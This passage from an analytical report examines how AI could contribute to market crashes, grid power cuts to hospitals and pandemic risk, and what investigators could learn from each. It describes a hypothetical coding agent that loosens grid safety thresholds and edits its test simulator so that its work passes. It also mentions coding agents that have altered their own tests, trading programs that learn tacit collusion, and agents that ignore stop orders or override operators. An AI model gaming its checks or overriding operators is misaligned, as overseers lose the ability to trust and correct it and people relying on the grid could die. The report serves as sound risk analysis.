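Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Such a program keeps a running estimate of how much profit each action brings in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another. The programs played the trading game repeatedly until their behaviour settled. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, yet they made higher profits than competing traders should.

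The programs learned to trade cautiously in two ways. In some markets they learned a "price-trigger" strategy, in which each one trades gently until the price suggests that someone has traded aggressively. They then all trade aggressively for a while, which wipes out the gains from breaking the pattern. In other markets, the programs shared a bias in how they learned, as Knowledge at Wharton explains. When an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, a program became less likely to try it again. Since all the programs learned in the same way, they all became too cautious, which was profitable for them.

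Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair criticism of the word, and it may matter a great deal in court. But it does not change the result that separate programs, each told only to make money, found a joint strategy that nobody had written.

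We can learn less about crashes from this experiment. Dou and colleagues measured profits and how well prices reflected information, in a small artificial market with a much simpler kind of AI than the agents firms now use. The price-trigger strategy is worrying in one respect, because a price movement can make every program trade aggressively at the same time. It would take a different experiment to find out whether that could grow into a crash.

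Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance researcher, built a simulated stock exchange for language models in *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025). He told different agents to act as value investors, as traders who follow trends, or as dealers who stand ready to buy and sell. The agents followed their instructions, and the market showed some features of real ones, including bubbles. Lopez-Lira noted that similar prompts could produce correlated behaviour. If so, the risk depends on how varied firms' instructions are, as well as on how many firms use the same model.

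US Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee found more reassuring results in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They gave language models a classic laboratory test of herding, in which each trader gets a private clue about what an asset is worth, sees what earlier traders did, and must decide whether to trust the clue or follow the crowd. The models relied on their own clues more than human participants had, so they were less likely to inflate a bubble by copying each other. However, they did herd when Hansen and Lee explicitly guided them to maximise profit, because following the crowd is sometimes the best way to make money. Most real trading firms would presumably give their agents a similar instruction.

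In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026), a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The project will compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the models act alike. BIS and its partners, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, have not yet reported results.

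### Would AI make markets more or less steady?

Hansen and Lee's main result is one of the better arguments that AI could steady markets. People panic, copy each other and sell because they cannot bear to lose any more. An agent that instead traded on its estimate of what a share was worth would buy when others were dumping it, which would slow the fall. The end of the flash crash offers some support for this. Five seconds was too short for human investors to think, but long enough for orders to build up again, and many of those orders must have come from machines.

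The weak point in this argument is that firms may not choose the calmest agent. In March 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, noted that firms deciding whether to use AI agents may not take account of the harm the agents could do to others, such as making markets more prone to sharp movements. A firm whose agent sells first in a panic saves money, but the sale lowers the price for everyone else. Human traders also gain by selling first, but they can't all sell within a second, as AI agents could.

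How much this matters today depends on what firms let AI do. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), there was little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in core trading and investment. One reason was that firms thought the systems too unpredictable to be worth the risk. In June, Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

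It may already be changing. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives figures from a survey of financial firms that the Bank and another UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October 2026. Among firms that answered the full survey, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with what the survey called conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover every part of a firm's business, so we can't tell from them how many agents were placing trades.

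The Bank's language has become more urgent over the same period. In 2024 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned about "deep trading agents" that their owners might not fully understand, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. Hall returned to the subject on 12 November 2026, when *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a warning that agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Two weeks later the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups.

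The committee judged that the most important financial functions still made limited use of AI agents. But according to Business Quarter, it warned that the agents could move deposits and investments faster and leave less time to respond, even if each agent did what its owner intended. So the Bank currently sees an AI-driven crash as increasingly possible, though the conditions for one are not yet fully in place.

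### What a crash would show

Suppose the pension fund scenario happens, prices fall by a tenth in five minutes, and investigators confirm that AI agents did most of the selling. The most useful discovery would be that agents from separate firms had behaved alike. Investigators could not infer this just from the agents all selling, because people sell in a falling market too. They would need the agents' records to see whether many agents had made the same decision from the same information before prices had moved far. If so, the finding would apply well beyond finance, since hospitals, power companies and armies may also come to rely on a handful of models.

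A crash that ended before supervisors had read the first alert would also show that trading software can do harm faster than people can intervene. The 2010 flash crash already showed this, but many firms' safety plans still depend on a person to approve or stop what an agent does. Breeden said in June that it was probably unrealistic to expect a person to oversee everything that agents do.

A crash could also reveal that the software had no off switch, or that nobody knew when to use it. On 1 August 2012, a botched software update caused the US trading firm Knight Capital's system to send millions of unintended orders. Staff could not work out what was wrong, and one attempted fix made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software would have stopped at once if staff had known what to turn off, and it was not resisting their efforts to stop it.

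For the same reason, we would learn almost nothing from a crash about whether AI systems have hostile goals. An agent that sells too fast because of a badly chosen score behaves much like the 2010 program. People who worry about loss of control and people who doubt it both already expect such failures, so the likelihood ratio for loss of control would be close to 1. A crash also wouldn't show that AI systems resist being shut down. The 2010 program stopped selling when the exchange paused trading, because it had no market to sell in.

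However, the crash would be evidence about loss of control if the agent had ignored an order to stop, opened new accounts or concealed what it held. If it had moved its orders to another exchange after one halted trading, investigators would have to ask whether it was just following its instruction to sell, or whether its owner had told it to stop. They would find the evidence in the agent's logs and in what its operators tried to do. The size of the fall in prices would not help them decide.

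A market crash is also unusually easy to undo. Every trade on an exchange passes through the exchange's computers, so its staff can stop all trading at once and later use the complete record to cancel trades. This makes a stock exchange an especially poor place to look for evidence of the harm that people who study AI risk worry about most, which is harm that nobody can stop or reverse.

Even so, not everyone gets their money back. In 2010 the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, so someone who had sold at 50% below it had to accept the loss. After Knight's accident they cancelled trades in just six stocks, and the firm had to find new investors within days to survive. A longer crash could bankrupt a bank or a pension fund before anyone decided which trades to cancel, and the damage might then spread to people who had never owned shares.

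### The dispute over 2010, and the reforms

People have argued about the cause of the flash crash ever since it happened, even though investigators had almost ideal evidence. They knew the time, price and account behind each futures trade, and the program central to their explanation followed a rule they could write in one sentence.

Early explanations included a hedge fund's large bet that share prices would fall, a sudden movement in the Japanese yen, delays in price-reporting systems, and traders flooding the exchanges with orders to slow down their rivals. When the regulators named the 75,000-contract sale, CME Group objected the same day. It said that the sale was only 1.3% of E-Mini volume on the day of the crash, that it was a genuine hedge, and that more than half of it had taken place while prices were rising.

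The regulators' figures partly support this objection. By the time the market reached its lowest point, the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts. But over the same minutes, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The program's sales were roughly as large as this excess, which the market failed to absorb. The program is therefore a plausible main cause, although others might have sold more without it, and the same sale might have done little harm on a calmer day.

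In 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, and US authorities accused him of helping to cause the crash. He had used a program to place large orders to sell E-Minis and cancel them before anyone could accept, which made other traders think that prices were about to fall. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. But by the authorities' own account he had switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, so his share of the blame remains uncertain. In a later paper with the same main title as Kirilenko's, *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen pointed to another weakness, a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line.

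The authorities took five years to accuse a man who had been trading openly on the exchange, so a crash among AI agents is unlikely to get a quick and agreed explanation. Investigators would have to explain why models with billions of parameters made particular decisions. They might have to rerun each model with the same information to see whether it did the same thing, and firms would have commercial and legal reasons not to help. Politicians would probably decide whether to act long before investigators had an answer.

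Regulators did not need to know what caused the 2010 flash crash, because their reforms dealt with the symptoms. When the staff report on the crash came out, Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said it reaffirmed the importance of steps the regulators had already taken, according to ThinkAdvisor (2010). In June 2010 the SEC had approved circuit breakers for individual shares, which paused trading for five minutes if the price of a large company's shares moved by 10% within five minutes. It later banned stub quotes and set clearer rules for cancelling trades. In 2012 it approved a system that blocks trades too far from a share's recent price, and tightened the older market-wide circuit breakers so that trading would stop after a 7% fall instead of 10%.

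These measures are sensible, and they work whether the cause is a badly designed program, a fraud or a panic. The market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, when investors panicked about COVID-19. But trading pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares, and dealers struggled to work out what the funds were worth while so much trading was stopped.

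The CFTC proposed broader rules in 2015 that would have required many automated traders to register and to keep records of their source code for inspection, but withdrew them in 2020. Nobody required programs that sell large orders to factor in the price. So a crash that erased $1 trillion for a few minutes led to better safeguards for the stock market but no general policy on automated decisions, even within finance. An AI-driven crash that ended as quickly could easily have the same result.

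The Bank of England seems to want to go further without waiting for a crash. Breeden's June speech raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a potential shift, after years of the Bank insisting that its existing rules were enough. In a letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) added that simulations could explore how to build public policy goals into the objectives of trading agents. That would address the proxy problem directly, if such goals can be specified.

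### Crashes that are only about AI

A headline about an "AI crash" may have nothing to do with trading agents. Share prices of AI companies may fall because investors doubt that the companies will ever earn enough to justify their spending. Early in 2026 investors sold shares in the largest AI and cloud computing companies for roughly this reason, according to the Bank of England's March record, and its November report describes repeated swings in investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings. A collapse in these prices could do far more economic damage than a flash crash, because so many lenders have financed data centres. But it would be evidence about AI companies' profits, and if anything it might suggest that the technology was less powerful than people had thought.

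Investors can also sell shares because they fear what AI might do to other businesses. The Bank linked a fall in software companies' shares in early 2026 to fears that AI would disrupt them. Those investors sold because they thought AI was very capable, but they were worried about competition, not safety. A false report that an AI system had escaped its developers' control could cause a similar panic, which would show only how nervous investors were.

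These cases could overlap with a crash like the one in 2010. If a large AI company announced poor results, trading agents might all sell its shares at once and turn a reasonable fall of 5% into a disorderly one of 20%. How far the price then recovered would help investigators separate the two causes. The part of the fall caused by agents reacting to each other should reverse once trading paused and other buyers had time to assess the shares, as most of the 2010 fall did, while the part caused by the poor results should remain.

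## Could an AI system cut power to hospitals while doing its job, and what would that show?

An AI system could cut power to a hospital while doing what its operators asked, because disconnecting customers is a normal part of running a grid in an emergency. Human operators and simple automatic switches have done it for decades. The Texas blackouts of 2021, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and the Iberian blackout of 2025 each make part of this scenario more plausible, although AI caused none of them.

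### How operators choose whom to cut off

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from moment to moment. When customers use more power than the power stations produce, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal level, which in the US is 60 hertz (cycles per second). If the frequency stays too low, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, which makes the shortage worse and can black out the whole grid. To prevent this, operators cut off some customers, a step called load shedding.

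*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the US energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards for the grid (NERC), explains how Texas cuts power in an emergency. Automatic switches have to disconnect at least 5% of demand if the grid's frequency falls to 59.3 hertz, 15% at 58.9 and 25% at 58.5. Such switches typically act within half a second. In a slower emergency, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, orders local companies to cut a set number of megawatts, and the companies choose which lines to switch off. They try to rotate the cuts so that nobody goes without power for long.

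The companies avoid lines that serve critical sites, such as hospitals, police stations, waterworks and the homes of people who depend on medical equipment. But a hospital or a gas pipeline gets on the list of critical sites only if it tells its utility that it qualifies. Otherwise, ERCOT has no way of knowing that the site is there.

### A small example

Suppose a controller has to cut at least 50 megawatts (MW) and can switch off either of two lines. Line A carries 50 MW, of which a hospital uses 5 MW. Line B carries 60 MW, all of it to homes. If the controller's objective is to cut as few megawatts as possible, it will switch off line A.

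The obvious remedy is to give the hospital's megawatts more weight than a household's. If each hospital megawatt counts as w household megawatts, cutting line A loses the equivalent of 45 + 5w megawatts and cutting line B loses 60. The controller cuts line B instead of line A when 45 + 5w is more than 60, which requires w to be more than 3.

| Is the hospital on the list? | Weight (w) | Cost of cutting A | Cost of cutting B | Line the controller cuts |
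|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 50 | 60 | A |
| Yes | 3 | 60 | 60 | Either |
| Yes | 4 | 65 | 60 | B |
| No | 100 | 50 | 60 | A |

In the last row, even a very large weight makes no difference, because the controller has nothing to apply it to. An absolute rule against cutting off hospitals would fail for the same reason.

Megawatts are also a poor measure of harm. Suppose 20 people on line B rely on oxygen machines that use about 350 watts each, or 0.007 MW in total. With the hospital's weight at 4, the controller would keep their power on only if it counted their electricity at more than 715 times the normal value. Giving all medical uses the same weight would protect the hospital, which probably has a generator, at the expense of people who probably don't.

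### Texas, and the gaps in the list

In February 2021 a severe cold spell froze power stations and gas wells in Texas while people were turning up their heating. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, ordered the first power cuts at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, but power stations kept failing and the grid's frequency kept falling. At one point its staff had nine minutes to stop another 17,000 MW of power stations from disconnecting, which might have blacked out the state. By that evening the cuts had reached 20,000 MW, the largest controlled load shedding in US history, and they went on for nearly three days.

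More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them because of the power cuts. The causes of death included hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic losses at $80–130 billion.

Some of the cuts made the shortage worse, because Texas gets much of its electricity from gas, and gas wells and processing plants need electricity. Most of the wells and plants that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the critical list, so local companies did not know to spare them. The omissions may be partly due to the state's application form, which excluded "field services" and could have put gas producers off applying. Texas changed the wording the following month.

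Cutting power to a gas plant raises the same problem as cutting power to a hospital, but it can also reduce the electricity supply. If a gas plant uses 5 MW and supplies fuel to a 200 MW power station, a controller that cuts it off to save 5 MW could lose 200 MW of supply. Nobody could set the right weight for the plant's consumption without first working out what depended on it. After the blackouts, Texas set up a committee to map the state's electricity supply chain.

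The missing entries were not the main cause of the disaster. Freezing and other weather effects accounted for 58% of the fall in gas production. Loss of power accounted for between a fifth and a quarter, and FERC and NERC could not tell how much of that share came from load shedding rather than storm damage to power lines. Of the gas-fired generating units that ran short of fuel, 60% had trouble before the load shedding began.

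Putting every important site on the list would not solve the problem either, because each added site means longer cuts for everyone else. ERCOT has to keep 25% of demand in reserve for the automatic switches, and at the worst point it needed to cut up to 28% by hand. If the lines serving critical sites carried another 30%, the 28% would have to come from the remaining 45%, and more than 60% of the unprotected customers would be without power at any given moment.

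The city of Denton lost its gas supply during the crisis and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. The people responsible knew what they were switching off and had no good alternative. If an AI system cut power to a nursing home, that alone would not prove that the system had made a mistake, since a careful person might have done the same.

### An agent that changes the safety limits

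So far the controller has only chosen among lines. An AI agent that maintains the grid's software would have many more options, including changing the rules for when equipment shuts down.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical utility that uses a coding agent. The agent is scored on how many outages occur and on whether its code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds, and outages become rarer. The new code might fail the simulator's tests, so the agent changes the simulator too. Both measures look good until a fault that should have shut down one piece of equipment causes a huge blackout.

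This is a thought experiment, although Marklund and colleagues point out that coding agents have altered the tests of their own work to get better results. They use the thought experiment to argue that the danger comes from competence, because an agent acting at random would be unlikely to get a single change accepted into the utility's code, let alone find two that conceal each other's effects.

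They also try to prove something much more general. A consequentialist objective, in their terms, is one that scores outcomes without regard to how the agent achieved them. They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which can be no higher than what people would achieve without the agent's help. Their main theorem gives the least information a designer would have to supply about people's preferences for a highly capable agent to stay above the threshold:

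information needed ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × D

An "outcome" here is a complete future history of the system. Attainability is the highest chance a capable agent would have of bringing about any single history if it tried. The designer doesn't know in advance which acceptable futures will be possible, so the objective has to cover many of them. If attainability is one in a million, the objective has to cover roughly a million futures.

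D measures how hard it is to pick out an acceptable outcome. Let t be the safety threshold, on a scale where 1 is the best possible result. Let e be roughly the result that a very capable agent would achieve if its goal had nothing to do with what people want. Then, in bits,

D = t log₂(t ÷ e) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t) ÷ (1 − e))

Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single acceptable outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes of data, and that the designer would need millions or billions of these descriptions. They conclude that nobody could write a safe objective of this kind.

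The conclusion depends heavily on e. If t is 0.5 and e is 0.01, D is only about 2.3 bits. With an attainability of one in a billion, the designer would need at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot to learn about people's preferences, but a large company could collect it. To reach terabytes for each outcome, e has to be extremely small, meaning that practically every future a misdirected agent might bring about would be worthless to us. People who already fear very capable AI will find that plausible, and people who don't will reject it, so the theorem mostly restates their disagreement more precisely.

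The theorem also assumes that learning how people feel about one outcome provides no information about how they feel about any other. But an agent that learns people mind a hospital losing power at 6 p.m. can guess that they would also mind at 7 p.m. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous. I find this less convincing for a grid, where a few principles about safety margins and vulnerable people would cover many cases.

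Two of their other points seem sound whatever the value of e. First, a designer can correct any particular failure after discovering it, for instance by locking the simulator, but can't list all the failures beforehand. Second, limiting what the agent can do may make a flawed objective useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some agent with restricted abilities will do better than no agent, even if its designer has supplied very little information. They leave open whether their results apply to systems that stop learning before deployment, as most do today, or to objectives that people keep updating.

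### Spain and Portugal, and the case for automation

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European grid in over 20 years. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW and took 16 hours to restore power fully, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours.

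The cause was excessive voltage. Generators disconnect when the voltage gets too high. Many of them had been helping to hold it down, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and set off the next. The first 355 MW of generation disconnected at 12:32:57, around Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 MW one second after that. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco.

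Automatic load shedding activated in both countries but could not save the grid, because it is designed to correct a shortage of power. It may have made matters worse, since voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power. A controller that could respond to an emergency only by cutting off customers would have failed here, however well it chose which ones to cut off.

Rules written by people also had gaps. Conventional power stations in Spain had to help control the voltage by matching a target at least 75% of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly they should react to a sudden change, and imposed no financial penalty for missing the target. A power station could therefore comply all year without helping when the grid most needed it, so the 75% rule was also a proxy objective.

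The blackout is also a reason to give machines more control. Spain had equipment called shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but staff had to connect them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists the lack of automation among the causes. If a person had to approve every action on a grid, they could not respond in time in an emergency like this one.

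However, the missing automation could have been a simple device that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a fixed level. It would have been fast enough, and an engineer could check its behaviour completely. Learning systems are more useful for problems with too many possibilities for a fixed rule, such as choosing which of thousands of lines to cut, but a good objective is also hardest to write down for those problems.

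The panel's findings also make the coding agent's actions harder to judge. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, only slightly below the voltage at which generators disconnected. Many generators also had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. An engineer might sensibly have loosened some of those settings so that generators could stay connected during a brief surge. If investigators find that an AI agent has loosened a safety limit, they still have to work out whether the change was reckless or an improvement.

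### How much control AI has now

Grids are already highly automated, but most of the automation follows fixed rules or solves equations that engineers wrote. Grid operators use machine learning mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and to spot equipment that may be about to fail. In 2025 California's grid operator planned to test generative AI on reports of equipment outages, which does not involve controlling the grid. For years, researchers have trained AI agents to run simulated grids. No large grid operator is known to let a learning system decide by itself which customers lose power, as the hypothetical power cut would require.

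McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, mentions work funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to train AI agents to defend the control systems of waterworks against attackers in real time. Such an agent would presumably need permission to block commands or disconnect equipment. If it mistook an operator's emergency command for an attack, it could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

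In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They advised operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to make sure the equipment can run without the AI. They said large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, and its rules for such systems include human oversight and automatic record-keeping.

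*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers a more detailed approach. It recommends asking what could go wrong where the system will work, what the system could affect and what it has permission to do, then giving it only the permissions its task requires. An AI system could recommend which line to cut without being able to cut it. If that would be too slow, it could control the switches but be unable to edit the critical list, the safety thresholds or the simulator that tests its code. This would block both changes that Marklund's imaginary agent made.

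Stix and colleagues also sort events into three grades, using 12 scenarios from earlier publications. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and falls short of what US agencies count as a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. Their chart of the scenarios uses economic impact as a stand-in for both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop.

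One night without power at two hospitals would count as a deviation. A disaster on the scale of the Texas blackouts, which cost $80–130 billion, would be far too costly to count as one. But cost is a poor guide to whether people have lost control, since staff at ERCOT, the state's grid operator, were in charge of the load shedding throughout.

### Backup power, and who would die

Most power cuts to hospitals would probably kill nobody. US safety codes require emergency power to reach a hospital's essential equipment within ten seconds, and hospitals in Spain and Portugal ran on generators during the 2025 blackout. But generators can fail. When Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in 2012, NYU Langone hospital lost its backup power and staff had to evacuate about 300 people, carrying patients down dark staircases.

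Suppose that each hospital's backup generator has a 1% chance of not starting. If a controller cuts grid power to two hospitals, the chance that at least one is left without power is about 2%. If controllers on different grids make the same mistake 50 times, the chance that at least one hospital is left without power rises to about 63%. Nearly all of these incidents would be near misses, which tend to make people more confident. By the time a generator failed, operators might have dozens of apparently successful cuts on record.

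People at home have less protection. The deaths in Texas included a disabled man of 60 who died of hypothermia and an 11-year-old boy who died in bed of carbon monoxide poisoning. The blackout of August 2003, which affected much of the northeastern US, caused an estimated 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. A long power cut to a residential area would probably be deadlier than an AI system cutting power to a hospital, though it would get far less attention in the news.

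A hospital can also have electricity and still be unable to work normally. On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Hospitals lost access to patient records and postponed operations. Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego later examined scans of hospitals' internet-facing systems and found signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. The scans could not prove that CrowdStrike caused every disruption.

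CrowdStrike had software for checking its updates before release, but a bug in that software let the faulty one through. The coding agent's simulator approves dangerous code because the agent has changed the simulator, while CrowdStrike's checker was simply wrong, but in both cases customers are relying on a test that misses the danger. The outage also spread in a way that a power cut can't, because hundreds of hospitals on different grids can fail together if they bought the same product. If many utilities bought the same AI controller, one bad objective could cut off hospitals in several countries.

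### Finding the cause

Investigators of the hypothetical power cut would have to consider at least three explanations. The controller might have had a bad objective or bad data, an operator might have given the wrong command, or an attacker might have broken in.

If the utility has kept good records, investigators can give a copy of the controller the same information and see which line it cuts. If it cuts line A again, they can add the hospital to the critical list and rerun it. If the controller then switches to line B, the problem was missing data, and if it still cuts line A, the weight on hospitals was too low. If the copy chooses line B on the first run, the command may have come from somewhere else, and the next step is to check which account sent it. This method works less well if the AI system doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, because investigators would have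 to run it hundreds of times and compare how often it chooses each line.

Attackers usually leave different traces. In late July 2026, someone disrupted the control systems of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. McLaughlin reports that in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator arrived at the treatment plant to find the pump wasn't working. It looked like an ordinary fault, and workers restored the water within a couple of hours by running the pump by hand. Braham's officials learned that other towns had the same problem only when they spoke to the state's IT staff.

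The Hacker News (2026) describes FBI and Environmental Protection Agency findings on similar incidents in at least seven states. Somebody had remotely changed the passwords and network addresses of small industrial computers that control pumps and valves, so operators could no longer monitor or control them. Some places lost water pressure or had flooding. At least one organisation found that its controllers' program files no longer matched the originals. Investigators could rule out an accident within days because mechanical wear would not change a password.

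They had much more trouble establishing who did it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reported that intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible. According to Schneier's *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems* (2026), President Trump rejected this and blamed Minnesota, calling its officials "grossly incompetent". As of 12 August, the US government had not officially named a culprit, and neither Iran nor any of the best-known hacking groups linked to it had claimed responsibility.

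The public evidence doesn't suggest that AI played a part. McLaughlin describes devices that anyone could reach over the internet, some of which still had the manufacturer's default password. An attacker could have used AI to find them more quickly, but the traces on the devices would look the same. To know whether AI made a difference, investigators would need the attacker's computers or the records of any AI company whose model the attacker used.

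Telling an attack from a malfunction would be harder if the utility used an AI agent like the one Marklund and colleagues imagine. In the water incidents, altered program files pointed to an intruder, but this agent alters program files as part of its job. Investigators would have to trace each change to an account and find out whether the agent or somebody else was using it. The intruder might be another company's AI system, as in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

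An attacker could also leave the controller alone and delete the hospital from the critical list. The controller would work perfectly and cut line A, and the replay would point to missing data. To catch this, investigators would need a history of the list that the attacker could not edit. But finding an intruder doesn't prove that the intruder caused the power cut. US officials have warned for years that a China-linked group called Volt Typhoon is hiding in the control systems of American infrastructure in case of conflict. An honest search after an AI failure might well uncover hackers who had nothing to do with it, and the utility and its AI supplier would both have an incentive to blame them.

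Investigators of a real blackout would also have to consider far more than two lines. The Iberian panel took almost 11 months to publish its final report, which found several interacting causes, and deciding who was liable was not part of its job. A government that asked whether an AI caused a blackout could easily get a similar answer, in which the controller's objective is one of six or seven causes.

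### What the power cut would show

If investigators confirmed that the controller had cut off the hospitals because its objective ignored them, that would clearly prove that an AI system can endanger people by competently pursuing an objective that sounds harmless. The controller would have achieved its objective, which was to keep the grid in balance at the lowest cost. This would be a stronger demonstration than a trading crash, whose trades an exchange can cancel, because deaths are irreversible.

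If the hospital was missing from the list, the outage would reveal a problem with the records, and much of the lesson would apply to human operators too. Such a list failed badly in Texas in 2021. An AI system with access to a map might do better than a person, because it could notice that line A served a hospital, but it would use that knowledge only if its objective gave it a reason to.

The operators' behaviour could reveal too much trust in automation. Suppose a member of staff had to approve each cut and had nine minutes to decide, as ERCOT's staff had at their worst moment, but approved the hospital's line in five seconds. If the same person had approved the previous 500 recommendations without changing one, the approval step provided very little protection. If the controller had acted within half a second, nobody could have intervened, and the fault would lie with whoever decided that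 human supervision would be enough. Investigators should also ask how quickly staff could take over. Manual control saved Braham, and *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) credits a water tower with keeping one town supplied. Most grids have no comparable reserve that could supply everyone for hours while staff relearned manual control.

The power cut would not show that the system wanted to hurt anyone. A system that wanted to kill patients would cut line A, and so would one that only wanted to cut as few megawatts as possible, so the choice is not evidence for either goal over the other. Investigators could distinguish the two in a simulation by swapping the hospital with 5 MW of homes on line B, so that each line carries the same load as before. The system that minimises megawatts would still cut line A, which now serves only homes, while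 the one that wanted to kill patients would cut line B.

One power cut also would not confirm Marklund and colleagues' prediction that such failures get worse as AI becomes more capable. A very simple program would also have cut line A. A more capable system might have noticed the hospital and spared it, or might have discovered that it could improve its score by editing the simulator. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to test weaker and stronger systems in the same simulated emergencies and compare the results.

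The incident would be much stronger evidence about loss of control if records showed that the system had edited its own safety tests, restored a setting after staff changed it, or kept the hospitals disconnected when operators tried to reconnect them. Overriding the operators would be the strongest evidence, because a badly chosen weight can't explain it. Even then, investigators would have to rule out a more ordinary fault, such as a program that recalculated which line to disconnect every few seconds and couldn't register that a person had overruled it.

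## Could a small group make a pandemic with an open model, and what would that show?

No small group is known to have caused a pandemic, with or without AI. AI models can now answer many written questions about virology better than most virologists. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, which used mid-2025 models, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the work than those with only the internet. Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is, partly because AI has improved a lot since then.

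The group in the pathogen scenario intends harm, so the question is how much a model would help. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other tools. A correct answer from a model provides no uplift if the user could easily have found it in a textbook.

### From knowing to doing

Knowing about a pathogen isn't enough to cause an outbreak. A group would have to obtain or make the pathogen, keep it infectious, produce enough of it and spread it, without getting caught or falling ill first. If a plan has five stages and the group has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, its chance of completing all five is about 3%. If AI raises the chance at two of the stages to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 10%. But if the group has only a 1% chance at one stage, even perfect help with the other four can't raise the overall chance above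 1%.

CeSIA's *Misuse Risks*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, lists barriers besides knowledge, including laboratory skills, controlled materials and equipment, and complex testing. It cites an estimate that in 2022 about 30,000 people worldwide could follow even basic instructions for assembling a virus. Some of their skill is tacit knowledge, which is learned through practice and hard to write down. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, says an untrained person more often lacks skill than knowledge.

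AI most obviously lowers the knowledge barrier. A model can explain publications, help plan an experiment and suggest why one failed, which is part of what a supervisor does for a student. It can't supply money, materials or manual skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can also increasingly run specialised biological design software by themselves. This could let people use tools they couldn't use before, and let experts test far more designs. If laboratories also become automated, manual skill may matter less.

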